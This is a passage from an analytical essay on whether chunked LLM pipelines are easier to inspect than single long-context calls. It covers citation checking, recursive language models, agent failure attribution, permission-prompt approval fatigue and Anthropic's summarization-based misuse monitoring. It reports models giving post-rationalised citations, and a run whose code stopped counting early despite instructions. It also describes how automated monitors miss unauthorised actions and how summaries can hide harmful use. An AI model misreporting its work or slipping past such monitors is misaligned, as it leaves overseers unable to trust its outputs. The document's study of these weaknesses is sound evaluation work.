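| 1,600 | 4 | 19 | 3 | 11 |

With 1,600-line chunks, ten of the 15 attack logs fit into a single call, compared with four at 200 lines. The larger chunks greatly reduced false alarms, especially for Pro, but both models missed about as many attacks as they did at 200 lines. Both did best at 400 lines, the researchers' default, perhaps partly because the researchers had refined their prompts on some of the same scenarios, probably at that chunk size. With so few attacks, a difference of two or three could also be due to chance.

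False alarms are much easier for a security analyst to check than missed attacks. For a false alarm, the model gives a time, the relevant log lines and an explanation, so the analyst can look it up and dismiss it. Anand and colleagues focused their error analysis on false alarms, partly because a missed attack often leaves no output to study. Even with 200-line chunks, a model that overlooked an attack could return the same empty result as for a harmless chunk. In this experiment, smaller chunks mostly added false alarms and did not make missed attacks easier to spot.

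Comparing runs with different chunk sizes would have exposed some of the missed attacks. Pro found all five data thefts at 400 lines and only two at 1,600. An analyst with both sets of results would have seen 14 to 18 new flags in the 400-line run, three of them for real thefts. The analyst would have had to investigate every new flag to find those three, but that would be much less work than rereading the logs.

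### The comparison nobody has published

None of these studies measured how visible each method's errors are, and no published study appears to have done so. Such a study would need the same model to process the same documents both ways, and two groups of people to check the results with equal time and access to the source. One group would see the single call's answer, and the other would see the pipeline's answer and its intermediate outputs. The researchers could then compare how often each group caught errors and how often it rejected correct answers.

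The inspection company could run a small version of this. It would choose sets of reports whose true count an engineer had already established, and give each group two hours per set. It would have to analyze omissions and false entries separately. Otherwise, the group with the table might seem better at checking only because the pipeline had made more of the errors that are easy to find.

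## Can citations or a later check make a single call inspectable?

Comparing a pipeline's table with a bare answer of 17 is somewhat unfair, because a developer can ask the single long-context call for evidence. The model would name each site it counted and cite the two passages that record the fault there, so a person could check 34 short passages instead of 200 reports. Alternatively, the developer could use further calls to check the finished answer one claim at a time. If either method works well, there is much less reason to split the input.

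### How to attach evidence to an answer

One method is to have the model cite passages as it writes. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a program numbers every sentence of a long document. In a single call, the model reads the numbered text and writes its answer as a series of statements, each followed by the numbers of the sentences that support it. Anthropic's developer platform documentation, *Citations*, describes a similar feature that splits documents into sentences and returns each claim with the location and text of the passages cited for it. Software copies out the passages, so the model cannot misquote them. The software developer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern under the name Deterministic Quoting.

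The model can also copy the supporting words itself, and an ordinary program then searches the source for them. The search takes almost no computing time and usually allows for small differences, such as in capitalization.

Later calls can also check a finished answer. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) describes a method in which one call splits a summary into claims, and a separate call compares each claim with the source and estimates the probability that it is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole summary, under the simplifying assumption that the claims are independent. A final call can revise the summary using the criticisms. This is also a chunked pipeline, but it splits the answer instead of the input.

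Asking for citations can make the answer worse. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested seven existing models on 1,000 questions, and all seven had lower average correctness scores when they had to cite while answering. GPT-4o's score fell from 78.2 to 69.4, while Claude 3 Sonnet's fell only from 78.3 to 77.6. The loss does not seem inherent in citing, because an 8-billion-parameter model trained on examples with citations scored 71.7, compared with 67.6 after ordinary long-context training. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

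A citation can fail in several ways. The quotation may not appear in the source, or it may appear there but not support the claim. It may also support the claim even though the model based the claim on something else.

### Does the quotation exist?

Anthropic guarantees that its citations contain valid pointers to the documents, but not that everything will have a citation. It advises developers who ask for several fields, such as a site, a date and a fault, to check that each one came back with a value and at least one citation. The feature also cannot cite scanned PDFs that have no extractable text, which could be a problem for old inspection reports.

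The better models now copy quotations accurately too. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of four clinical guidelines. The models had to follow every claim with a verbatim quotation. Eleven did so for more than 90 per cent of their claims, and all 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations were in the guidelines. The other three, all small models, did so for between 36 and 57 per cent.

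These answers were short, with Claude Opus 5 making about three claims in each. Quotations may be less reliable when one call has to produce many. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026) built a knowledge graph, a database of relations, that records which hospitals use which software and which products connect to each other. For each type of relation, one call read a whole web page and listed the relations it found, each with an unbroken quotation.

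About 9% of quotations were splices, where the model joined two genuine pieces of the page and dropped the few characters between them. The rate was 6% when the model reported one relation in a call and 15% when it reported four to seven. Duran and colleagues see this as a sign that output gets worse as a model has to report more at once. But they did not vary the number of relations experimentally, and pages with more relations may also have been longer or more complicated.

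Splicing a quotation can change its meaning. If a report states that a valve "showed no signs of corrosion", dropping "no" produces the quotation "showed signs of corrosion". A program that accepts any close match would accept it. Duran and colleagues' program looks for quotations where at least 75 per cent of the characters match the page, but not as one continuous passage. It replaces them with the full text from the page, which would restore the missing "no", and sends the relation to another call that reads the whole page.

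For the inspection reports, a single call would have to produce 34 quotations from about 400,000 tokens. That is well outside the range Duran and colleagues reported, so their 15 per cent isn't a forecast for this case. But the trend favours a pipeline, in which each leaf call quotes from one short report. A single call that uses pointers would avoid splices but could still point to the wrong sentence.

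### Does the quotation support the claim?

Even with recent models, quotations that don't fully support their claims are a much bigger problem than quotations that don't exist. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave a judge model each claim and its quotations, without the rest of the guidelines, and asked whether the quotations covered every point in the claim. If the quotations missed any details, a model then looked for further evidence in the sections that the answering model had read.

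| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims the quotations fully support | The same, after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 wrote, for example, that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The passage it quoted recommended the aspirin but did not mention 12 weeks. Most failures were of this kind, and outright contradictions were rare. The large improvement after the search suggests that the missing details were usually in the guidelines and the model had quoted too little.

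This is better than inventing the details, but it still leaves work for the checker. Someone who sees a genuine quotation about aspirin may accept the whole sentence, including the part that needs another source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that longer claims had less support, though length did not explain all of the difference between models. Explicitly asking for quotations that covered every point helped most models somewhat.

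Models can also cite too much. In *ResearchQA* (2026), a test on scientific papers, citation precision ranged from 0.491 to 0.776. Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the most complete answers but had the lowest precision, which the researchers attribute to over-citing. A person has to read unnecessary citations to find out that they are unnecessary, even though they don't make the answer false.

### Can another model check the support?

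A company might prefer to have a model check the quotations. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model configurations on citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Some citations were sound. In others, Verma had replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or changed only the page number. If a citation gave a page, the model saw only the text of that page and had to judge whether it supported the legal claim.

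The models caught 93 to 100 per cent of the unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61 per cent of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. When they missed a wrong page, it was usually because the page was about the right subject. Telling the models to verify support on the cited page helped, but it also made them reject more sound citations.

It is hard to tell how much of a model's detection rate reflects accuracy and how much reflects a readiness to flag citations. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6 per cent of the wrong pages but also flagged 34.9 per cent of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4.1 per cent of the sound citations but caught 36.5 per cent of the wrong pages. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort did better overall than either, catching 59.8 per cent of the wrong pages and flagging 13.1 per cent of the sound citations. The true detection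 rates may be slightly higher, because a neighbouring page sometimes supports the same claim. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

The equivalent mistake in the inspection example would be a quotation that comes from the correct site but describes a different valve. Many models would probably miss this error even though it is local.

Splitting an answer into claims seems to be the easier part of claim-by-claim checking. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the answer, and the model had missed only three claims. Another 13 of the extracted claims were hard to interpret on their own, for example because of an unexplained "she".

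George and Stuhlmüller found that judging the claims was harder. They tested models on pairs of summaries, one of which contained a subtle invented detail. ChatGPT classified 71.2 per cent of the summaries correctly when it checked each claim in a separate call, and 63.3 per cent when it listed and checked them all in one. GPT-4 did barely better when it checked claims separately (76.2 per cent) than when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning (75.5 per cent). The advantage of separate calls may not hold for newer models either, since Fox and colleagues' single call with reasoning caught more omissions than their pipeline did.

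George and Stuhlmüller also read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on whether claims in summaries of academic papers had support. They agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts but only 66 per cent of the "unsupported" ones. Using the criticisms to revise GPT-4's own summaries reduced the estimated number of unsupported claims per summary from 0.84 to 0.46. These estimates came from the same kind of check, so any errors it tends to miss would remain in the revised summaries without affecting the estimates.

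What the checker is given may also matter. In one step of Duran and colleagues' pipeline, a model reads a whole page and decides whether it supports a proposed relation. The model accepted 162 of 176 true relations without the extracted quotation and 141 with it. Duran and colleagues suspect that a weak quotation anchors the model's judgement. They do not report whether the quotation also led the model to reject more false relations among the 40 other test cases, so it may have made the model stricter without making it less accurate overall.

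Too little context causes a similar problem. A later step in the pipeline uses a panel of five calls, which normally receive at most 6,000 characters around the quotation. The panel rejected 594 relations that the whole-page step had confirmed, but 391 of those relations were correct. The decisive evidence was often elsewhere on the page, such as in a heading above a row of customer logos. In *FABLES*, too, a model judged claims about novels better with the entire book than with selected quotations.

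Quotations help people because they save reading, but a model needs little compute to read a 2,000-token report. The company could therefore have a model judge each claimed fault from the full report, without the quotation, and ask an engineer to review any case where its verdict differs from the original answer. Nobody has shown that quotations anchor people in the same way.

### Did the model use the passage it cited?

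A passage can support a claim without having had any part in producing it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation post-rationalised if the model already knows the answer and then finds a document that agrees with it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching for passages and giving them to the model with the question.)

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured this by taking a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages it had received. They replaced the number throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original number was presumably relying on memory. Across six open models, this happened for 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the claims they could classify. In the four largest models, 89 to 100 per cent of the remembered claims still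 had a citation.

The rate also depended on the size of the change. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was 8.5 per cent when the new date was two to five years from the original and 17.6 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years away. In some of these answers, the model may have rejected the source as implausible. About a quarter of all its answers gave the altered date but warned that the source appeared to be wrong, which helps a checker.

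An automatic support checker did no better than chance at identifying the remembered claims, but this may have been largely because the checker was weak. A simple search for the stated date in the cited passage would have worked far better. For one model, the passage contained the date for none of the 35 remembered claims and for 96.5 per cent of the others that had citations. Abbas and colleagues argue that the checker's failure is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. This is a good argument about ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain the result here, because the edited passages contradicted the remembered dates.

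Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested a model's citations by copying four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited for that claim, without changing any facts. When they repeated the question, the model cited the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 per cent on one based on other web pages. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film, but moved its citation from the article about him to the plot of a cartoon.

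Those four words were "Heath Ledger plays the", and the cartoon's plot mentioned the Joker, so the altered passage appeared to offer some support. The experiment shows that superficial wording can attract a citation, but it is weaker evidence that the model ignored the original article when it first answered. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct answers, and found that this training did not make their citations more reliable.

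Once someone has checked a claim, it hardly matters whether the model relied on the evidence it cited. A confirmed repeat at Site 14 belongs in the count even if the model guessed 17 first. Reliance matters more for the parts of an answer that nobody has checked, because if the model didn't rely on its citations, sound citations are weaker evidence that it worked carefully through the rest.

The company could adapt Abbas and colleagues' method by removing a fault from one of the cited reports and asking again. If the site then has no recurring fault, the count should fall to 16. With a single call, each test means processing all 400,000 tokens again, whereas the pipeline would have to rerun only one leaf call and the matching step.

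### Hits without misses

Even perfect citations do not reveal what an answer leaves out. *Attributable by Construction* gives an example of a single-call summary of news reports about a drug recall. The summary linked an impurity to an outside solvent supplier and cited a report in which the company said so. The summary omitted another report, in which investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant. A reader who checked the citation would have found support for the claim about the supplier and no sign of the disagreement.

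Duran and colleagues' results have the same limitation. Their pipeline kept 71 per cent of the correct relations that its extraction step had proposed, but the main test left out any relation that this step missed. Three identical calls on one page returned 1, 39 and 2 relations, and every quotation in the shortest list could have been accurate despite the omissions. As with the attack logs, comparing several runs would expose some of the omissions.

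Some claims also have no single short passage that supports them. *Where did you get that?* (2025) gives annotators the example of a summary stating that some countries have passed laws to protect sea turtles. The evidence is one sentence about Mexico and another about Malaysia, and neither supports the general claim alone. Two citations are enough here, but a claim about most countries, or about the tone of a novel, might need hundreds.

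Scoring rules can hide this gap. In *LongCite*, a statement without a citation gets full marks if the judge considers it a summary of earlier statements or reasoning based on them. The sentence "17 sites have a recurring fault" could therefore get full marks with no evidence for the total.

If an engineer reads the 34 passages cited from the inspection reports and confirms all 17 pairs, the company knows that at least 17 sites have a recurring fault. This might take half an hour, at about a minute per passage. If the company only needs to know whether there are at least ten such sites, the engineer can stop after confirming ten. For that question, a single call with good citations may be easier to inspect than a pipeline. The call could also cite the site description showing that pump 2 is the north pump, a connection that the pipeline lost.

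But the exact count also implies that no other site has a recurring fault. If each site has five reports, there are 40 sites, and the answer has no citations for 23 of them. Checking those sites for missed faults would mean reading 115 reports, which would take about 11.5 hours at six minutes each.

The developer could ask the single call to cite evidence for those sites too, such as a sentence in each report stating that the seals were in good order. That would catch some misses, but it would not help where an inspector had written nothing about the seals. Covering seals, valves and pumps in all 200 reports would also take up to 600 citations in one answer. If the model had to copy them out as quotations, the output would be long, and splices seem to become more common in long outputs. With a separate call for each report, each answer would need only three citations.

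## Who can read a record of hundreds of calls?

Making a separate call for each inspection report keeps every answer short, but someone then has to check 200 of them, which takes about 20 hours. That pipeline is modest and has a fixed structure. Some newer systems make hundreds or even thousands of calls to answer one question, and the model decides during the run how to divide the work. People may not read the trace of such a run, even if it is complete.

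### A model that writes its own pipeline

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the input as a variable in a programming environment. The main model, called the root, receives only basic facts about the input, such as its length and opening words, and writes code to look at parts of it. The environment runs the code and gives the root a shortened version of the printed output. The root keeps writing code this way until it returns an answer.

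The code can also call a model, including inside a loop. A few lines can split a document into 500 pieces, send each piece to a sub-call and store the results in another variable. The root doesn't have to read those results, because it can write code that counts or combines them.

Letting a model write code and call other models can improve accuracy a great deal. In OOLONG, a test where each question depends on nearly every line of a long list, GPT-5 scored 44.0 when it read the list directly and 56.0 when it acted as the root model and made sub-calls to GPT-5 mini. In OOLONG-Pairs, which asks for every pair of users who meet some condition, the scores were 0.1 and 58.0. Sub-calls explain only part of the gain on OOLONG-Pairs, since GPT-5 scored 43.9 there when it could write code but not call another model.

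Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also published several runs step by step. In one, the open model Qwen3-Coder received 787 general-knowledge questions, each labelled with a user number. It had to list every pair of users who both had at least one question about an abbreviation or about a description or abstract concept. The run went as follows:

1. The model printed the first few lines to see how the data looked.
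2. It sent the questions to sub-calls in batches, asking for the category of each question.
3. Its code grouped the categories by user and found 131 users who met the condition.
4. Its code paired these users and stored the pairs in a variable. (There are 8,515 ways to pair 131 users.)
5. The model tried to return the stored pairs, but the attempt failed.
6. It checked the pairs, then repeated the classification and pairing several times.
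7. When the system prompted it to finish, it wrote out a new answer instead of returning the stored pairs. The new answer was wrong.

A reader who knows some programming can check the logic behind all 8,515 pairs by reading the pairing code once, since it is only a few lines long. The same reader can also see from the record that the final answer did not come from the stored pairs. Nobody could have discovered this by checking the sub-calls, which might all have been correct.

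The record does not show whether the stored pairs were right. To check them, someone would have to read the 787 questions and categorize each one. A single user wrongly included among the 131 would add 130 false pairs to the list. The record also does not make clear why the model abandoned an answer it had already built. The researchers think the likely causes were a prompt they had not tuned for this model and a lack of training in this way of working.

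In another run, the same model had to determine which of two categories was more common among 3,182 questions. It made hundreds of sub-calls and gave the right answer, but the published counting code stops after the first 1,000 questions, even though the model was instructed not to estimate. A reader could find this in one line of the code, but could read hundreds of correct sub-calls without noticing it.

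Some runs are shorter. GPT-5 made about ten sub-calls for a simple task on which Qwen3-Coder sometimes made hundreds or thousands. In one run, GPT-5 had to find the winner of a beauty pageant in 1,000 documents. It searched them by keyword, sent a promising passage to one sub-call, and used two more to confirm the name. Anyone could check the answer by opening the document that contained the passage. However, some of the search terms came from the model's prior knowledge of such festivals, and a reader can't tell from the record what a different search would have found.

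### Reviewing the code once or every time

A fixed decomposition is much easier to supervise than one that a model rewrites for each question. An engineer can review the inspection pipeline's matching code and leaf prompt once, and does not need to repeat this for later batches of similar reports unless someone changes the code or prompt. The model may still misread a report, but the code will not stop halfway through the table or return something other than the count. With a recursive language model, someone has to review the division of work after every run.

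The division also affects accuracy. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that a run's first attempt at dividing the task mattered to the final result, although models often recovered from a bad start. Adding examples of good runs to the prompt improved both the first attempt and the final result. On a separate set of problems made of many linked parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent on its own, 50.6 per cent as a recursive language model, and 65.6 per cent when the prompt also explained how to divide the problem and check each part. A more predictable division may therefore make answers more accurate as well as easier to review, at least when the developer knows how the problem is structured.

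For a task that recurs every month, a company could have a model write the code and an engineer review it, then reuse that version as a fixed pipeline. This is less useful for a question asked only once, because the review might take longer than the answer is worth.

Reviewers would also have to decide which errors matter. Some runs with correct answers contained code with syntax errors, which the model presumably fixed or worked around. An error in the trace of a run with a wrong answer may therefore not be the reason the answer is wrong.

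### Finding the step that went wrong

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well models can find the reason a run failed. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. They defined a mistake as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run had more than one decisive mistake, the task was to find the earliest.

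Three experts in AI agents spent 84.3 hours producing the correct labels, or nearly half an hour per failure. Sometimes they had to visit the same websites as an agent to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and settled these through discussion. Because the study treats their agreed labels as correct, it gives no separate figure for human accuracy.

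The researchers then asked models to find the mistake by reading the whole log at once, by reading it step by step until they saw a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained it. At best, the models named the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the exact step 14.2 per cent of the time. For a more mature, hand-designed system, no method found the right step more than 8.77 per cent of the time. These results come from models available by early 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, and current models would probably do better.

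The task was also harder than checking the inspection table. When agents work in turns, one mistake can affect everything that follows, and a judge has to decide which of several mistakes was decisive. The table's rows are independent, so someone who doubts row 143 can compare it with report 143. The agent logs are more like a recursive language model's run, where later code builds on earlier results.

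*TRAIL* (2025), another collection of agent traces, labels errors throughout each trace. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which tests a diagnostic method on the collection, reports that it contains 841 errors in 148 traces, or between five and six per trace on average. Their impact ranges from low to high. Someone who finds one error should expect others and cannot assume that the first one explains the result.

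Zhang, Yin and colleagues used only failed runs, so their judges knew there was something to find, as did the developers who used Ought's trace viewer. The inspection company doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so it first has to decide how much of the record to read.

### How many rows are enough?

Suppose that 4 of the 200 rows are wrong, and a checker compares n randomly chosen rows with their reports. The sample contains none of the wrong rows only if all four are among the 200 − n that the checker leaves out. The chance that it contains at least one is therefore:

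1 − [(200 − n)(199 − n)(198 − n)(197 − n)] ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197)

For a sample of 20 rows, the chance is 34.6 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the checker needs to sample 105 rows, more than half the table.

These figures assume that the checker recognises every wrong row in the sample. The last column of the table below shows the results if the checker recognises each one only 39.4 per cent of the time, the rate at which participants in Park and colleagues' study reported an omission. Those participants were judging a model's moral reasoning, so the figure is only an illustration.

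| Rows checked | Time, at six minutes a row | Chance of finding an error if the checker recognises all of them | Chance if the checker recognises 39.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 hours | 34.6% | 14.9% |
| 50 | 5 hours | 68.7% | 34.0% |
| 105 | 10.5 hours | 95.1% | 60.5% |
| 200 | 20 hours | 100% | 86.5% |

Even the less reliable checker would probably find at least one error by reading the whole table, but would have only about a 2 per cent chance of finding all four. To get an exact count, the company needs to find every error that affects it.

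Sampling works much better for common errors. If 40 of the 200 rows were wrong, perhaps because the model had misunderstood the prompt, a careful check of 20 rows would find at least one of them about 99 per cent of the time. But a sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even if 26 rows were wrong, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about one time in 20.

Sampling leaf calls makes sense because there are many of them and each can be wrong independently. But a checker should read all of the code and merge steps, because there are usually few of them and one mistake can spoil the whole answer. A random sample of Qwen3-Coder's sub-calls would not have revealed that the model returned a different answer from the one it had stored. Sampling single rows also doesn't help with global errors, such as the pump with two names.

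### Approving without reading

Detection rates may also fall as a check goes on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, originally asked users for permission before it changed files or ran commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93 per cent of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. The company calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives an approval rate of 97 per cent.

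Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. In each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

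Anthropic was studying its own product and used the results to support making automated checks the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Approving a command is also different from comparing a row with a report, so 13.6 per cent is not an estimate of how many bad rows an engineer would catch. The study is still a good reason not to rely on a checker who has clicked "approve" 200 times.

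People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a permission request. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. They may have read the plans more carefully, or the plans may have contained more to disagree with. If careful reading explains even part of the difference, a company would do better to ask an engineer to approve how a pipeline divides the work than to ask for 200 separate approvals.

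A model can also do the repetitive checking. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

In an earlier version of the check, reducing false alarms also meant missing more unauthorised actions. A fast first stage checked each action and flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. A second stage then reasoned about the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent. In a record of 1,000 sound steps, a person would then have four to examine instead of 85. But the share of real unauthorised actions that the check missed rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent, in a test with only 52 such actions. A company that uses a model to screen its rows would still have to plant some errors to find out how many the screening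 misses.

### Who checks the summaries?

Another way to reduce the reading is to summarise the record and use the summary to decide which parts to open. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic described this approach in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. The company had released a feature that let Claude operate a computer, and wanted to detect misuse that no single interaction would reveal. For example, a request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

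The system is itself a chunked pipeline. A model first reduces each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. A further call reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, assigning a level of harm and citing representative interactions. Staff then review the users whose activity looks most concerning. Merging is useful here because it brings together interactions that look harmless separately.

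Anthropic's staff checked the first level by comparing summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, for deciding whether there was harm. A summary could pass with minor deficiencies.

Sumers and colleagues say the second level is harder to check because it contains more abstract conclusions. A reviewer first read the report on a user and, if they agreed that it indicated a possible violation, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable in practice. They also tested the harm classifications against the reviewers' judgements.

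This procedure is good at catching false accusations, because someone opens the original interactions before the company acts. It is worse at catching reports that make a harmful user look harmless, because they give the reviewer no reason to open the originals. The reviewer then concludes from the summary alone that there was no violation.

If 2 per cent of first-level summaries are seriously incomplete, a user with 200 interactions will have about four such summaries. A click farm would still be visible because it repeats the same behaviour many times, but a single serious act might go unnoticed if it happened in one of those four interactions.

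The obvious remedy is to open some interactions at random even when the report looks harmless. For Anthropic, according to the post, reading unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at its scale. The inspection company, by contrast, owns its reports and has only 200, so it could reserve part of its sample for the 23 sites that the pipeline did not count, where an overlooked fault is most likely to have changed the answer.

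### Steps that nobody kept

All these checks require someone to have saved the intermediate outputs, because a model's own context may not contain them. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes a model that can pass a sub-question to a fresh copy of itself. When the copy finishes, the system adds only the copy's answer to the original context and discards its reasoning. The basic version also removes the sub-question from the original context, but another version in the paper keeps it.

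The text is discarded to save space, and a developer can store it elsewhere but has to arrange this deliberately. Someone who saved only the final context from the basic version would have a list of answers without the questions. The same problem arises in Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's system, where the root receives only shortened printouts of its code's output, so a complete trace must also include the sub-calls and variables.

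Customers also see the reasoning inside a call only if the provider shares it, and GPT-6 Astra's missing reasoning summaries showed that the provider may not. A company can still save every call's prompt and output, which for the inspection table are the report and its row.

Even a complete record may be too long to read. Yang and colleagues prove that a model using recursive calls can carry out very long computations while keeping each context small. Each call needs the input plus a few extra tokens to track its place in the computation. About 20 binary digits, for example, can identify any step in a computation of a million steps. But the method in their proof may require a chain of calls about as long as the computation itself.

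A person could check any one of those million calls and learn almost nothing about whether the final answer was right. The theorem is also weak evidence that people can divide a problem without losing context, because every call in the proof has access to the whole input. It shows that a computation can always be broken into small steps, but not that a person checking those steps would find them meaningful.

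## How much accuracy is inspectability worth?

A chunked pipeline can be less accurate than a single long-context call and still leave fewer errors in the answers people act on, provided that checkers catch enough of its mistakes. Let p_h be the share of the single call's answers that are wrong, and p_c the share for the pipeline. Let d_h and d_c be the two detection rates, the shares of those wrong answers that a check catches. If someone corrects every error that a check catches, the share of answers that remain wrong is p_h(1 − d_h) for the single call and p_c(1 − d_c) for the pipeline. The pipeline leaves fewer errors if:

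d_c > 1 − (1 − d_h) × p_h ÷ p_c

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that their model was wrong on 14.0 per cent of questions with an ordinary chain of thought and 18.2 per cent when it answered sub-questions in separate contexts. These error rates only illustrate the method here, because they come from short questions without documents. The detection rates in the table are assumptions, because nobody appears to have measured them for the two approaches side by side.

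| Single call's errors caught (assumed) | Single call's errors left, per 1,000 answers | Share of its errors the pipeline's checker must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140 | 23.1% |
| 10% | 126 | 30.8% |
| 50% | 70 | 61.5% |
| 90% | 14 | 92.3% |

If a checker catches 10 per cent of the single call's errors, 126 of the 140 remain. The pipeline starts with 182 errors, so its checker has to catch more than 56 of them, or 30.8 per cent, to leave fewer. In general, the pipeline's catch rate has to exceed the single call's by more than (1 − d_h)(1 − p_h ÷ p_c). This gap shrinks from 23.1 percentage points when nobody catches the single call's errors to 2.3 points when a checker catches 90 per cent of them, but the pipeline's checker then has to catch more than 92.3 per cent.

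The threshold depends on the ratio of the two error rates. On the science questions in OpenBookQA, separate contexts raised errors from 9.0 to 14.3 per cent. If checkers catch 10 per cent of the single call's errors (d_h), they would have to catch more than 43.4 per cent of the pipeline's. On TruthfulQA, where errors rose from 21.3 to 24.7 per cent, they would have to catch more than 22.4 per cent. Better models could therefore raise the threshold. If a single call is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a pipeline 2 per cent, the pipeline's checker has to catch more than half of its errors even if nobody catches any of the single call's.

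The estimates are also imprecise. With 1,200 questions, the true gap could plausibly be about three points larger or smaller than the measured 4.2, so the 30.8 per cent threshold could be anywhere from about 18 to 40 per cent.

Global errors limit d_c. A checker who compares each row with its report will always approve the pump with two names. If 40 per cent of the pipeline's wrong answers were global errors like this one, the checker could catch at most 60 per cent of the wrong answers, which is too few if checkers catch half of the single call's errors.

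### Adding the other costs

Counting the surviving errors leaves out what it costs to find and fix the others. For either approach, the expected cost of one answer is:

p(1 − d)H + pdR + (1 − p)fA + V

H is the harm of a missed error, and R is the cost of repairing a caught one. The checker wrongly flags a share f of the right answers, and each false alarm costs A to sort out. V is the cost of routine review, including the model calls. The company should choose the approach with the lower total.

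The next table applies this to the inspection reports, in hours of an engineer's time. Only the error rates come from an experiment; the rest are assumptions. To keep the sums simple, we assume a flagged answer takes equally long to resolve whether it is right or wrong.

| | Single call | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 14.0% | 18.2% |
| Wrong answers caught | 10% | 50% |
| Right answers wrongly flagged | 2% | 10% |
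| Routine review of each answer | 0.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolving a flagged answer | 20 hours | 1 hour |

The last row heavily favours the pipeline because resolving a doubt about a bare count means recounting from the reports. Over 1,000 counts, the pipeline's checker would flag more than five times as many answers as the single call's, but resolving them would take 173 hours, compared with 624 for the single call.

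Adding routine review brings the totals to 1,124 hours for the single call and 2,173 for the pipeline. The single call leaves 126 wrong counts and the pipeline leaves 91. With the pipeline, the company would spend about 1,050 extra hours to avoid 35 errors, or about 30 hours per error. That is worthwhile if a wrong count could make the company cancel a repair programme, but not if the number is only for an internal newsletter.

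The result is sensitive to the detection rate. If the pipeline's checker caught 35 per cent of wrong counts instead of 50, avoiding each error would take about 133 hours. Below 30.8 per cent, the pipeline would leave more errors than the single call, so on these figures it would not be justified however harmful each error was.

A single value for H also hides differences between errors. Counting 16 sites instead of 17 may not matter, but overlooking a cracked seal might be dangerous. If checkers mostly catch harmless mistakes, the company will overestimate what it gains from checking. It should therefore calculate detection rates separately for the errors it cares about most.

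### When there is nothing to trade

Sometimes the pipeline is more accurate as well as easier to check. This can happen with long inputs, as when GPT-5 did better on long lists by writing code and making sub-calls than by reading them directly. Suppose the two error rates were reversed, with 18.2 per cent for the single call and 14.0 for the pipeline. If checkers caught 10 per cent of the single call's errors, about 164 would remain in 1,000 answers, compared with 140 for the pipeline without any checking.

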